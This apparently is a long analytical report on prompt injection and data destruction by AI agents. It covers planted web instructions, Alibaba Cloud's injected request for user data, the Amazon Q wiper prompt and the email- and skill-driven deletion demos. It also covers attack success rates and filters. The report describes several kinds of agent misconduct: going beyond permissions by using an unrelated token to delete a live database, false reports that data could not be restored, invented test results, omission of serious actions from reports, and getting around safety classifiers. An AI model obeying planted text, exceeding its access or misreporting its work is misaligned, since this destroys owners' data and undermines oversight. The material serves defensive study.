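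| Apparent purpose | Instructions | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, usually by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal information or copyrighted text | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Reveal whether a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replace the system's task, for no clear reason | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source, person or website | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

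Only 13 instructions were meant to steal data, and nine of those told the system to reveal its own standing instructions. Another 157, listed in the table as disruption, were meant to make the system run harmful commands, such as deleting files or a database. Together these make up about 1% of the total. They were aimed mainly at customer-service agents. Khodayari and colleagues consider this worrying despite the low numbers, because such agents often have access to customer records and internal systems.

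Website operators wrote about 81% of the instructions found on their own sites in the Common Crawl data. Users wrote fewer than 2%, for instance in forum comments. Most of the instructions were thus part of a dispute between websites and the companies that collect their text, and very few resembled an attack planted by a criminal on someone else's page.

The counts also show why a trend like Google's is hard to interpret. Just 54 templates accounted for 95% of the instructions. One of them, which asked for a story, appeared on 1,463 pages but only two hosts. A single website owner can change the page count considerably by adding a line to every page. If Google counted pages, a handful of people could have produced much of its 32% increase.

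Neither search is good at finding skilful attacks, because both start from known phrases that a competent attacker has good reason to avoid. The EchoLeak email, which Microsoft's filter missed, would probably have escaped a phrase search too. An attacker can also show one version of a page to a visiting agent and another to everybody else, including Common Crawl's software. Google's search method therefore partly explains the low sophistication it reports. Google acknowledges that its method may miss unusual wording and that Common Crawl leaves out most social media and sites that require a login or block crawlers.

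Other attackers want money. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in July, three months after Google published its results, the security firm Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to get agents to make cryptocurrency payments. Such an instruction is harder to dismiss as a prank than an order to tweet like a bird, but finding the text does not show that any agent paid.

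Most of the planted instructions also seem to be ineffective. Khodayari and colleagues had 13 models summarise pages containing them, and even the most susceptible combination of model and page format followed the instructions only about 8% of the time. But a model that writes summaries has fewer ways to do harm than an agent that can run commands, and a criminal can try another wording if one fails.

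### Alibaba Cloud's questions to agents

Many of the instructions that websites plant for AI systems are defensive. In December 2026, Alibaba Cloud, a large company that rents out computing power and storage, admitted to using one that went much further than asking AI systems to stay away. A developer had an AI agent look up information about his account through the company's official command-line tool. After about an hour, the tool began answering some requests with a long error message in English, written for the agent, instead of the information he had asked for.

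The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that the message requested the developer's login name, email address and code repository address, as well as details of his network and computer. It also requested the agent's name, model, task, instructions and list of tools. None of this was necessary for the queries. According to KIberblick's *Alibaba-CLI schickte Agenten Prompt Injection* (2026), the message threatened to refuse the agent's requests if the agent did not comply and offered further access if it did.

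The developer sent nothing and tried to find where the message came from. He repeated the requests with a separate program that checked the server's identity, and found that he was connected to a genuine Alibaba address. The message appeared only when a request carried the exact text that identifies Alibaba's tool, and small changes to that text brought back ordinary errors. These checks suggest that the message came from Alibaba's service rather than an impostor on the network or a tampered copy of the tool. However, they were all run on one person's computer, and another user of the same forum could not reproduce the behaviour.

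Alibaba Cloud's reply on 2 December largely settled where the questions had come from. Its customer service said on the Chinese platform Weibo that frequent requests from the developer's agent had triggered a defence against abuse. It said the questions were meant to help tell suspicious automation from normal use, and that the company would use the answers only for security. It promised to apply such measures only where it had conclusive evidence of abuse, and to stop sending them as prompts.

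The company blamed frequent requests, but that explanation is incomplete because a single request was enough in the developer's tests. The Hacker News suggests that his earlier hour of heavy use might have had a lasting effect on his account or connection, but nobody has confirmed this. KIberblick adds that the security researcher James Kettle had published the same text about 40 minutes before the developer's trouble began. Kettle had received it from a different website, which he was testing with an AI tool under a private programme that rewards people for finding flaws. It is unknown whether that site had any connection with Alibaba Cloud.

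No agent is known to have sent the data. The developer's agent did not, and Alibaba Cloud has not said whether it received answers from others. Since agents often run without anyone reading each message, some owners may not know whether theirs replied. KIberblick advises them to search their logs from late November onwards.

### Whether a security measure can be an attack

Alibaba Cloud has authority over its own service, so it can slow down a customer who sends too many requests, demand proof of identity or refuse to answer. Websites already make visitors solve puzzles to prove they are human, and few people would call that an attack. The company also probably asked for less than a thief would have, since the list contained no passwords.

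But the company had no authority over the developer's agent or the files on his computer, so it was an outsider to both. Its message tried to get the agent to gather information that the server could not otherwise see and send it without asking the developer, which is prompt injection by any ordinary definition. Because the company targeted a system in use without permission, the case belongs with the real attempts that caused no known harm. A good motive affects how much blame the company deserves and what it would probably have done with the data, but not what the agent would have done.

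Some customers might have agreed to send the data to get their access back. Alibaba Cloud could have found out by sending an error message that asked customers to get in touch. It addressed the agent instead, which made customers less likely to be the ones deciding whether to send the data.

Alibaba Cloud's *AI Mode* describes a milder way to detect agents, an optional setting that labels each request as coming from an AI agent. The company uses the label for troubleshooting and statistics. The label reveals nothing else about the user, but it would not catch abusers, who can leave the setting off.

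Two Linux projects, NetworkManager and systemd, mark agents' submissions to help maintainers find those that no human has reviewed, without the agent's owner having to switch anything on. *Open source set a trap in the file the agent obeys* (Churchill, 2026) describes how NetworkManager's instruction file tells agents to include an obscure word in everything they submit. Agents that contribute to systemd must add to the project's front page a note that a person has to remove by hand. A contributor might not welcome this, but the instructions are in a file that the project's agents are supposed to follow, and they do not ask for private data.

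Alibaba Cloud's approach is also a problem because criminals can copy it. If agents learn to answer security questions from a cloud company, they will be more likely to answer the same questions from someone pretending to be one. A rule that lets an agent send data only to approved addresses would not have helped either, because the message told the agent to reply to Alibaba's own domain.

KIberblick argues that agents should treat whatever a tool returns as content, not as instructions, and that the program around the model has to enforce this. It cites ARTEX, the AI-driven program that one of the attackers in the Dragos study used. ARTEX labelled its tools' output as untrusted, but its model carried out a planted command anyway, so attackers' agents can evidently be manipulated too.

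### How common real attacks are

These cases cannot show what share of agents have been attacked, because nobody has published both how many agents are in use and how many outsiders have attacked. Even a complete list of known incidents would give only a minimum number of attacks.

The known cases came to light partly by luck. Khan noticed the failed builds at Cline because he kept checking on a weakness he had already reported. Cline discovered that its credential still worked when someone used it to publish a package publicly. A thief who quietly kept the credential might have gone unnoticed for much longer. Forever Security was already monitoring the computer with the planted file, and the Alibaba developer took the trouble to investigate an odd error. Most owners have no security firm watching their agent and would probably not examine every message it receives.

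A theft through an agent may leave few traces in the victim's own records, as with ShadowLeak. Companies that discover a theft may prefer not to publish it, or may never establish that an agent was involved. Some attacks therefore probably remain unknown, but it is unclear how many.

Other habits of reporting make attacks look more common than they are. Security firms have products to sell, and a planted instruction makes a good headline even if it is a joke. Several articles can describe one event; the AI Incident Database, for example, groups five reports under the Cline case. Writers also group together attacks on agents and attacks that use AI. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), for example, describes attackers' use of generative models as "industrial-scale". That refers to criminals and spies using AI for their own work, and is little evidence of how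 often they manipulate someone else's agent.

The web searches come closest to measuring how common attacks are, but they measure only how often people plant instructions on public web pages. They suggest that open attempts at theft or destruction were rare there up to early 2026. They cannot show whether such attempts are rare in email, shared documents or customer forms, where many of the researchers' demonstrations took place and which no public archive covers. Email companies and the makers of agents could fill part of this gap by publishing how many attempts they block, though those figures would leave out the attacks their filters miss.

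## Deleted files: planted orders, misplaced helpfulness and accidents

Khodayari and colleagues searched the web and found far more planted instructions to run harmful commands, such as deleting files, than to steal data. Some of these may have been jokes, but deleting files is also easier than stealing data, which requires all three of Willison's conditions. Deletion requires only an agent that reads untrusted text and has permission to delete.

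Blocking the routes by which data can leave, as vendors have done to fix most leaks, therefore does nothing to prevent the destruction of files. If the shopkeeper's agent could receive email but not send anything, a stranger's email might still get it to empty the order folder. Permission to change files can be as dangerous as permission to delete them, because an agent can destroy a file by overwriting it, as Hardy's compiler did with Tymshare's billing records.

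Deleting files gives a criminal nothing to sell, and the attacker may never learn whether it worked. The victim can also restore the files if a copy survives, whereas nobody can take back a leaked medical record. This may be why the best-known real attempt to make an agent delete files looks more like a protest than an attack for profit.

### The planted order in Amazon Q

Amazon Q Developer is a coding agent for the code editor Visual Studio Code. In July 2025 a hacker planted an order in version 1.84.0, an official release, to wipe users' computers. 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*, which broke the story, reports that the hacker claimed to have started by proposing a change to the project on GitHub, as any member of the public can.

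*Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), a bulletin from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, explains how a stranger's proposed code ended up in a release without approval. The system that built the extension held an access token with broader permissions than it should have had. The hacker used the token to add code to the project, and the next release automatically included it. Cline later made a similar mistake when it let credentials for its test versions publish ordinary releases too.

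The code was supposed to start Q's command-line agent and tell it to delete the user's files, then use any Amazon cloud accounts set up on the computer to delete servers, stored data and user accounts. The hacker wrote this order as a direct prompt, as a user would, rather than hiding it in something the agent would read while working. The script in the poisoned Nx packages also used a direct prompt.

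According to AWS, the order never took effect because of a syntax error. The official vulnerability record, reproduced in Tenable's *CVE-2025-8217*, says the planted code ran whenever the extension started, but the error broke its call to the agent. The incident therefore didn't show whether Q would have obeyed. SC Media reports that the hacker claimed to have made the wiper "defective" on purpose, as a warning, and to have wanted to see whether Amazon would publicly admit to bad security. The syntax error is equally consistent with that claim and with an ordinary mistake.

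The hacker also claimed that the same access could have done much more damage. This is easy to believe, since someone who can add code to an official release can delete files without an agent's cooperation.

Amazon was slow to tell its users. The hacker proposed the change on 13 July, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hacker injects malicious, potentially disk-wiping prompt into Amazon's AI coding assistant*. AWS seems to have removed the planted text on 18 July, and it replaced the release with version 1.85.0 without an announcement. It published a bulletin on the evening of 23 July, after 404 Media had reported the story that morning. In the first version, AWS wrote only that someone had "attempted" a modification and that end users were unaffected. Two days later it acknowledged that the malicious code had gone out with the extension, and told users to remove every installation of 1.84.0.

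This was a real attempt, but AWS found no damage to any customer's systems. That claim is easier to check than Microsoft's about EchoLeak, because the faulty code was in an open-source program on users' own computers, where anyone with a copy could look for the error.

### A polite email and a Google Drive

In December 2025 the security firm Straiker showed that an ordinary email could get an agent to throw away files. The agent, part of a web browser called Comet from the AI company Perplexity, had access to the user's Gmail and Google Drive. *From Inbox to Wipeout* (Rousseau, 2025) describes how the user asked the agent to check the mail and complete any recent organisation tasks. The agent found a message that looked like a colleague's note about tidying the Drive, with steps that included deleting some kinds of file. It moved the user's files to the trash without asking for confirmation.

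Rousseau thinks the email's polite tone and orderly steps made the agent less likely to object. This is plausible, but she gives no success rates for different wordings. The experiment she cites found that politeness changed how accurately ChatGPT-4o answered multiple-choice questions, and she acknowledges that the experiment did not test agents.

She also compares the result to the 2014 Sony Pictures attack, in which malware permanently destroyed data. That comparison exaggerates the harm, because users can normally restore files from the trash. The damage would be more serious if nobody noticed the missing files in time, or if an agent also emptied the trash, which is one of the actions Rousseau wants companies to restrict.

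Whether this was prompt injection depends on what the user had authorised. The user asked the agent to complete tasks found in email, and the email contained one, so on a literal reading the agent did as it was told. Training it to rank instructions by source would not have helped much, because the outsider's request appeared to fit the user's, as the forged email from the shopkeeper's accountant did.

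However, the literal reading is too generous to the agent. People who ask for help with their tasks mean tasks from someone entitled to set them, and hardly anyone would let a stranger decide which of their files to delete. The email was an injection because the user would not have allowed the deletion if they had known who wanted it and what it would lead to.

But the agent would have served its user badly even if a real colleague had written the email, because the description of what to delete was vague and a shared Drive holds other people's work. The agent failed to check who had set the task, and it treated deletion as routine. Unlike the first mistake, the second can destroy files without an attacker.

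### A database table and a trusted file

In another demonstration, the destructive order was in a file that the agent was meant to follow. *We Asked an AI Agent to Close a Linear Ticket* (Migdal, 2026) describes a test by the security company Eve Security. A developer asked the agent in the code editor Cursor to carry out a ticket (a work request) from the project-tracking service Linear. The agent read the ticket and loaded a skill, a reusable set of instructions that a team writes for a recurring job. This one was supposed to standardise how the agent handled tickets. A few tool calls later, the agent had deleted a database table of insurance claims.

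The order was in the skill, although the title suggests that the ticket was to blame. Developers intend agents to obey skills and AGENTS.md files, so anyone who can alter one can give the agent orders. Migdal recommends that teams review skills as carefully as software from an outside supplier. Few companies would knowingly give an unreviewed program the password to their main database, but they may let an agent load an unreviewed skill because it seems only to format tickets.

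This was a controlled test, so no company lost any claims, and Migdal does not report how often the attack worked. Eve Security sells the kind of monitoring he recommends. An agent with database access could be expected to follow an order in a file it was supposed to trust, so the more useful finding is how normal the steps looked. Developers routinely read tickets, load skills and open databases, and a system that checks these actions one at a time might not flag any of them.

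### Deletions that nobody ordered

Agents have also destroyed data when, as far as anyone knows, no outsider was involved. Four well-documented cases had quite different causes.

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit, a service that builds software from plain-English requests. He had told its agent to change nothing without his permission, but this freeze depended on the model following the instruction. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted his live database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent working in development should never have been able to do this, and the company began automatically separating development databases from live ones.

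A few days later, a product manager named Anuraag Gupta asked Google's Gemini CLI, a command-line coding agent, to move some files into a new folder. Slashdot's *Two Major AI Coding Tools Wiped Out User Data* quotes Ars Technica's explanation of what went wrong. The folder did not exist, probably because the command to create it had failed, but the agent carried on as if it did. When Windows moves a file to a folder that doesn't exist, it gives the file the folder's name instead. Each file therefore replaced the one before it.

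In the third case, an agent deleted files in the wrong location. The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025) describes a Greek photographer, identified only as Tassos M, who was using Google's coding tool Antigravity in November 2025 to build a program for sorting pictures. When the agent tried to clear the project's temporary files, it erased his whole D: drive, bypassing the Recycle Bin. He had switched on a mode that lets the agent run commands without asking. He accepted part of the blame but argued that Google was also responsible because it had built a tool without safeguards against obviously dangerous commands.

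The fourth agent deleted a live database with an access token it had not been given. PocketOS makes booking software for car rental companies. On 24 April 2026, Cursor's agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's test environment when a login failed. Crane, the company's founder, reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the hosting company. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed the agent to delete the live database, which took nine seconds.

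The table shows what these users lost and what they got back.

| Case | Lost at first | Recovered | False statement by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Records on about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies | Yes, by restoring an earlier version | That restoring was impossible |
| Gemini CLI | All but one of the files it was moving | No | That the files were in an unknown location |
| Antigravity | Everything on the D: drive | Mostly not, but the user had other copies of most files | None reported |
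| PocketOS | The live database and, apparently, its recent backups | Yes, by Railway | None reported |

Crane's account is misleading if read alone, because he wrote it before the data was recovered. He thought then that he had only a three-month-old backup, because the others seemed to be gone. His customers were meeting people at the rental counter without any record of their bookings, and he spent the day helping them reconstruct reservations from payments, calendars and emails. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives Railway's side and reports that the company recovered all the data, as does Tom's Hardware.

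Crane and Railway also disagree about the token. Crane wrote that Railway gave every token full power. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, but concedes that Railway had made it easiest to create one with more access than the job required. Railway's website already gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the route the agent used did not. Railway has since added the same delay to that route.

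Reports of similar accidents have continued. Fortune (2026) interviewed Alexey Grigorev, a developer who lost a live system to an agent and restored it with Amazon's help. He still considered such assistants a great time-saver and referred to "mistakes I made". Claude Code allegedly wiped about 48,000 files from a developer's machine in under two minutes, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* traces the deletion to a kind of link that makes one folder appear inside another. A law professor also lost a syllabus and a year of lecture notes after asking an agent to renumber pages, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages*.

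### What the agents said afterwards

The Replit agent's false statement that Lemkin could not restore the database could have done more lasting harm than the deletion. If he had believed it, he might have given up on data that still existed. The agent had also invented test results and filled a database with 4,000 fictional people. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge such a claim.

ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident* quotes Gupta's agent admitting that it had sent the files "to an unknown location". This mistaken account might have encouraged him to keep looking for them. The agent had overwritten the files, and attempts to undo this failed, according to the AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence*.

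Three of the four agents produced dramatic apologies, and Crane's listed the rules it had broken. Crane calls this a confession and treats it as evidence of what happened. Other records can confirm parts of it, namely that the agent deleted the volume and that its rules forbade destructive steps nobody had requested. But when a user asks an agent why it did something, the model writes a plausible answer from the text in its context window, without a reliable record of what led to the earlier choice. Crane's agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment, which may be true, but the confession alone can't prove it.

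Such statements can also be wrong about simple facts. The Replit agent said it had destroyed "months of work", but Lemkin had been building his prototype for only days.

### Testing agents with ordinary faults

News reports of accidents can't show how often agents do harm without an attacker. Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Agent Meltdowns* by giving agents simple jobs and introducing ordinary faults, such as a missing file or a website that refused further requests. None of the material was hostile. The researchers looked for what they call accidental meltdowns, in which the agent responds to the fault with unsafe or harmful behaviour.

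They found at least one meltdown of medium or high severity in 1,297 of 2,000 runs (about 65%). The faults were clearly responsible for most of this. In 406 successful runs without faults, the same method flagged only three behaviours, two of them low severity. A language model graded the runs and agreed with human experts on the type of behaviour 96.5% of the time, but a second model agreed on whether a run contained a meltdown in only 82% of a sample.

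The 65% applies only to runs in which the researchers had arranged a fault, and none of their 13 categories is deletion, so it does not measure how often agents destroy something. The categories include disclosing secrets, hunting for hidden web pages and advising the user to weaken a security setting. Some of these would annoy many owners rather than harm them.

The results are most relevant to the first part of the PocketOS accident, in which an agent met an obstacle and looked for a way around it. In one test, an agent lacked permission to open a file. It searched the computer, found that it could use administrator rights, and printed all the computer's named settings, which included the secret value from the file and an unrelated access key. It then gave the user the secret without having opened the file.

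The program around the model can greatly affect this risk, so an owner can't judge it from the choice of model alone. Jha and colleagues ran GPT-5 in four different programs and asked it to summarise a file it had no permission to read. With two of the programs, the agent planned or tried to use administrator rights in one run out of 18. With Magentic-One, it did so in 14 out of 18.

Five of the 13 behaviours, including searching beyond the task and getting around access restrictions, were more common in newer and more capable OpenAI models. Jha and colleagues suggest that the skills that help a model overcome obstacles also help it get past barriers that exist for good reason. They call their evidence for this trend limited because they ran fewer tests on models other than GPT-5. In a small trial, Claude Opus 4.8 had meltdowns in 53 of 80 runs. Meltdowns were more common when the agent had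 orders to persist until it reached a goal.

Agents left about half of the more serious behaviours out of their final reports. Even when the behaviour had succeeded, they failed to mention it 41% of the time. An owner who discovers a deletion weeks later could easily miss its cause if they read only the final report.

### Telling sabotage from error

A deleted file looks the same whether an outsider or a mistake caused the deletion. Migdal points out that a database account doesn't show whether a person, a script or a language model is using it. Tom's Hardware said in 2025 that, as far as it knew, the Replit deletion had required no malicious prompt.

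The most useful record is a complete copy of the context window just before the deletion, with the source of each piece of text. In the Comet demonstration, it would contain an outsider's email asking for the deletion. In the Antigravity case, it should contain a request to clear temporary files, followed by a command that targeted the wrong location. Rousseau recommends that companies log which prompts, emails, tools and connections led to each action.

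Investigators also need the skills, instruction files and saved notes as they were at the time, because someone may have changed them since. The record should show which credential the agent used and whether the user had approved the command. It has to be stored where the agent can't alter it, since an agent that can delete files may also be able to delete the log, much as Ash deleted its own memory files. Keeping these records also creates a privacy risk, because they contain whatever private data the agent has read. Apiiro found secrets in saved transcripts.

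Even if the record contains a suspicious email, the agent might have deleted the files without it. Investigators could rerun the task several times on a copy of the system, with and without the email, to see whether the deletions depend on it. If the record contains no obvious order, an apparently ordinary fault may still be part of an attack. Jha and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which fake error messages worked as prompt injections.

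Without such records, we can say only that many accidents have no known attacker. In the four cases above, error is still by far the most likely explanation, because each user described a task that led naturally to the mistake and no one has reported that text from an outsider was involved.

### From accidents to attacks

Accidents show what an agent's permissions allow. If an agent can erase a live database by mistake, an outsider who controls the agent can make it do so on purpose. Accidents are much weaker evidence about whether an agent would obey an outsider. The four agents were trying to do their owners' work, and a blunt order from a stranger might have made them more cautious.

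A successful attacker could do more damage than these accidents did. The agent at PocketOS deleted one storage volume, but according to Abdelwahab, the token it found gave access to everything in the customer's account. Someone directing the agent could therefore have had it delete the rest as well.

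## How often agents give in, and what training and filters change

Researchers measure how readily agents obey outsiders by attacking them in tests and recording the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that make the agent do what the attacker wants. The lowest published rates are now well below 1% per attempt, but the same model's rate can vary widely between tests. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's results from February 2026 for Claude Opus 4.6, one of the two models in *Agents of Chaos*. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts at prompt injection failed. When the agent operated a computer through its screen, as a person would, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time.

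### What the rate depends on

How often an agent gives in during a test depends a great deal on the attacker's goal. In *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems*, Willison describes a Google DeepMind test of an imaginary email agent. The user has mentioned something private, such as a passport number, and asks for a summary of the latest email, which the attacker wrote. The attack succeeds if the agent sends the private information to the attacker's address. The success rate would probably be higher if the test also counted misleading summaries as successes.

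How often an attack works also depends on the agent's task and where the attacker puts the text. Instructions planted in an AGENTS.md file worked in more than 90% of Forever Security's attempts, compared with at most about 8% for instructions planted in web pages that Khodayari and colleagues had models summarise.

Some testers use a fixed list of attacks, which makes it easy to compare models. Others use adaptive attacks, which they revise after seeing how the agent responds. Google DeepMind automated this with programs that repeatedly rewrite an attack and estimate whether the new version is more likely to work. Defences that pass fixed tests have often failed against adaptive attacks. The Hacker News (2025) reports that adaptive attacks defeated the baseline defences in Google's own tests. A real attacker who cares about a particular target will adapt, so results from a fixed list can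 understate the risk.

The attack success rate also depends on whether the tester turned on the vendor's safeguards. In the test of Opus 4.6 on a computer screen, the safeguards reduced the success rate over 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%.

### What happens when an attacker keeps trying

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and one attempt's result has no bearing on the next. The chance that a single attempt fails is 1 − p, so the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times. The chance of at least one success is therefore

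1 − (1 − p)^k

The table applies this formula to three success rates.

| Success rate per attempt | After 10 attempts | After 100 attempts | After 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

A rate of 1% sounds low, but an attacker who can try 100 times has a better than even chance.

Real attempts are not independent. For Opus 4.6, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one of eight would succeed 79% of the time, and at least one of 200 would be practically certain to succeed. In the test, at least one of 200 attempts succeeded only 78.6% of the time.

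This is probably because some situations are much easier to attack than others. If one of ten agents always gives in to a certain attack and the other nine never do, the average success rate is 10% per attempt. An attacker who picks one of the ten at random and tries 100 times still has only a 10% chance of succeeding, although the formula gives more than 99.9%. Repeating an attack helps only if the agent might respond differently the next time.

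An attacker who learns from failures can do better than the formula predicts, because later attempts are more likely to succeed. For example, the researcher who impersonated Ash's owner succeeded only after switching to a private channel. But failed attempts can warn the owner, who may block the sender. The formula shows why a low success rate can still be dangerous, but it can overestimate or underestimate the risk for a particular agent.

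The outcomes of attacks on different people are also linked. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 notes that an attacker can send one email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a victim. At a success rate of 0.1%, the attacker would expect about one success on average. But if the thousand agents run on the same model, they are likely to react similarly. Most such emails might then fail on every agent, while an occasional one works on hundreds, even though the average success rate is still 0.1%.

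### A benchmark made from contest attacks

Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs public contests in which people try to manipulate leading models. It built its Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark from the attacks they submit, working with model developers and two government bodies that test AI, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

The version Anthropic used in September 2026 has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. In each scenario, the agent is writing code, using tools or operating a computer through its screen when it comes across the planted instruction. The attackers' aims include stealing private data, destroying data, taking over a system and making payments. Gray Swan removed duplicates from the contest entries and chose attacks that had worked on several models.

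The first three columns of figures in the table are Gray Swan's results for three Claude models. The last column shows the result of applying the formula to the single-attempt success rate.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts | 15 attempts, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% | 8.6% |

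The attacker's chances against Opus 5 and Fable 5 grew more slowly than the formula predicts, as they did against Opus 4.6. Fable 5.1 fits the formula, but it gave in too rarely for the fit to mean much. Anthropic counts five successful attacks against it in 7,124 runs, or about 0.07%, which the table rounds up. If the runs were independent, the result would be consistent with a true rate of about 0.02% to 0.16%. The rate for Opus 5 is well above that range, so Fable 5.1's improvement over it is probably real.

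Fable 5.1 was also more vulnerable when operating a computer through its screen than its overall rate of 1.0% suggests. Over 15 attempts, attackers succeeded in 4.1% of those cases, compared with 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in tool use. For someone who wants an agent to click through websites, the 4.1% is more relevant than the overall rate.

The figures above are for Fable 5.1, a recent model but no longer the newest. Anthropic released its successor, Fable 5.2, on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

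### Which results can be compared

The three Claude results are reasonably comparable with one another because Gray Swan used the same benchmark each time, left out Anthropic's special protections against prompt injection, and kept Claude's ordinary safety filters on.

Comparisons with other companies' models are less exact. The strongest rival, Gemini 3.7 Flash, gave in 9.2% of the time over 15 attempts, and most of the others between 24% and 53%. Anthropic understands that Gray Swan tested these models through their public services, which may have had extra protections, but those would have helped the rivals and so can't explain why Claude did better. Gray Swan also left Qwen 3.8 out of the screen-based scenarios. Those were the hardest for Fable 5.1, so leaving them out may have made Qwen's overall result look better than it should.

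Another problem is that the attackers tailored their attacks to particular models. Anthropic notes that those models usually do worse on the benchmark, so it reports results only for models that were not targets in the contests. This makes the comparison fairer, but it also means that nobody designed these attacks to defeat Fable 5.1. Someone who spent weeks studying that model would probably achieve a success rate above 0.1%.

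Fable 5.1's coding score also partly reflects the behaviour of an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. When one of Fable 5.1's filters detects possible misuse for hacking, it can pass the request to Opus 4.8. This happened in about half of the coding runs and 23% of all runs. The benchmark still gives a fair picture of the product, because customers' requests are handled the same way.

Attackers beat that older model, Opus 4.8, only once in the 1,653 runs it took over, a rate of 0.06%. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency's summary of an earlier Anthropic system card, gives a rate of 2.09% for the same model when attackers adapted their attacks on coding tasks. If both figures count individual attempts, the second is about 35 times as high. Adaptation may not explain the whole gap, because the tasks were different and the filter may have affected which runs Opus 4.8 received. Either way, comparing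 one model's figure from the first test with another model's figure from the second wouldn't show which model is safer.

In the adaptive test, 0.41% of attack attempts against Fable 5 succeeded, about a fifth of the rate for Opus 4.8. Attackers had 200 attempts at each scenario. If each attempt had an independent 0.41% chance of success, at least one of the 200 would succeed 56% of the time. The real figure could be much lower if a few scenarios accounted for most of the successes, so it helps when developers also publish results for repeated attempts.

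A model's resistance to direct prompt injection doesn't reliably predict how it will handle a hostile email. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that attacks typed into a chat rarely succeeded against GPT-5.6, but attacks that reached it through tools and outside content succeeded more often. The results for these indirect attacks are more relevant to owners who want an agent to read their email.

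The zero result for Opus 4.6 in coding is good evidence of a low rate in that test, but it doesn't prove that the rate is zero. An agent that gave in to 1.5% of attacks would still have about a 5% chance of resisting 200 independent attempts.

### Training models to ignore planted instructions

Developers lower these rates partly by training the model. They create examples in which a user asks for something and a tool returns text containing an unrelated instruction, then reward the model for finishing the user's task and ignoring that instruction. The training also has to include harmless documents that contain instructions, or the model may learn to treat all such documents as suspect. In 2024, OpenAI researchers described a ranking of instructions by source, called the "instruction hierarchy", and the later training by Guo and colleagues builds on that idea.

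Training a model to resist manipulation helps protect every agent built on it, so a small business that uses a well-trained model benefits without installing anything. But this resistance is a learned tendency, and the developer can't be sure how the model will react to an attack unlike those in its training.

A model that resists prompt injection better is not necessarily more careful in other ways. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test, but refused harmful requests from its own users less often than any other model in the comparison. These are different problems because users, unlike attackers who inject prompts, are entitled to give the agent orders, so the agent has to judge what they ask for rather than who is asking.

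Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards, accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5. A stranger who claims to have the owner's permission might therefore get further with Mythos 5.1, even though the newer model is better at ignoring planted text.

### Filters on what goes in and what comes out

A filter is a separate program, often another trained model, that checks the agent's work. Anthropic uses filters at two points. Its probes inspect the results of tool calls before the model acts on them and flag text that looks like a planted instruction. In Claude Code, the auto mode feature adds a classifier that blocks tool calls it rates as dangerous. Anthropic argues that an attack would have to get past both layers to succeed.

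A second filter helps only to the extent that it catches attacks the first one misses. For example, if two filters each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are unrelated, only 1% of attacks get past both. But if they miss the same attacks, 10% still get through, as they would with one filter.

The two filters probably make somewhat different mistakes. A skilful attacker can make an email look harmless, but a command to delete every file on the computer is still dangerous, and a filter on actions can catch it even if the filter on incoming text missed the email. Both could miss a forged email in which the shopkeeper's accountant asks for some invoices, because neither the email nor sending invoices to an accountant looks strange.

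Agents can also undermine filters without an attacker's help. While monitoring its own use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, it started other agents with their permission checks turned off. These incidents occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored, and the model was trying to complete the user's task. They suggest that a filter shouldn't rely on the agent's account of what the user has allowed.

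### How Google defends Workspace

Google combines training and filters in Workspace, its set of office programs, where the Gemini model can read a user's mail and documents. Google (2025) first described this layered approach in June. *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (Google DeepMind, 2025) introduces a paper, published a month earlier, on how Google made Gemini 2.5 more resistant to attack. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) explains how Google keeps the defences up to date.

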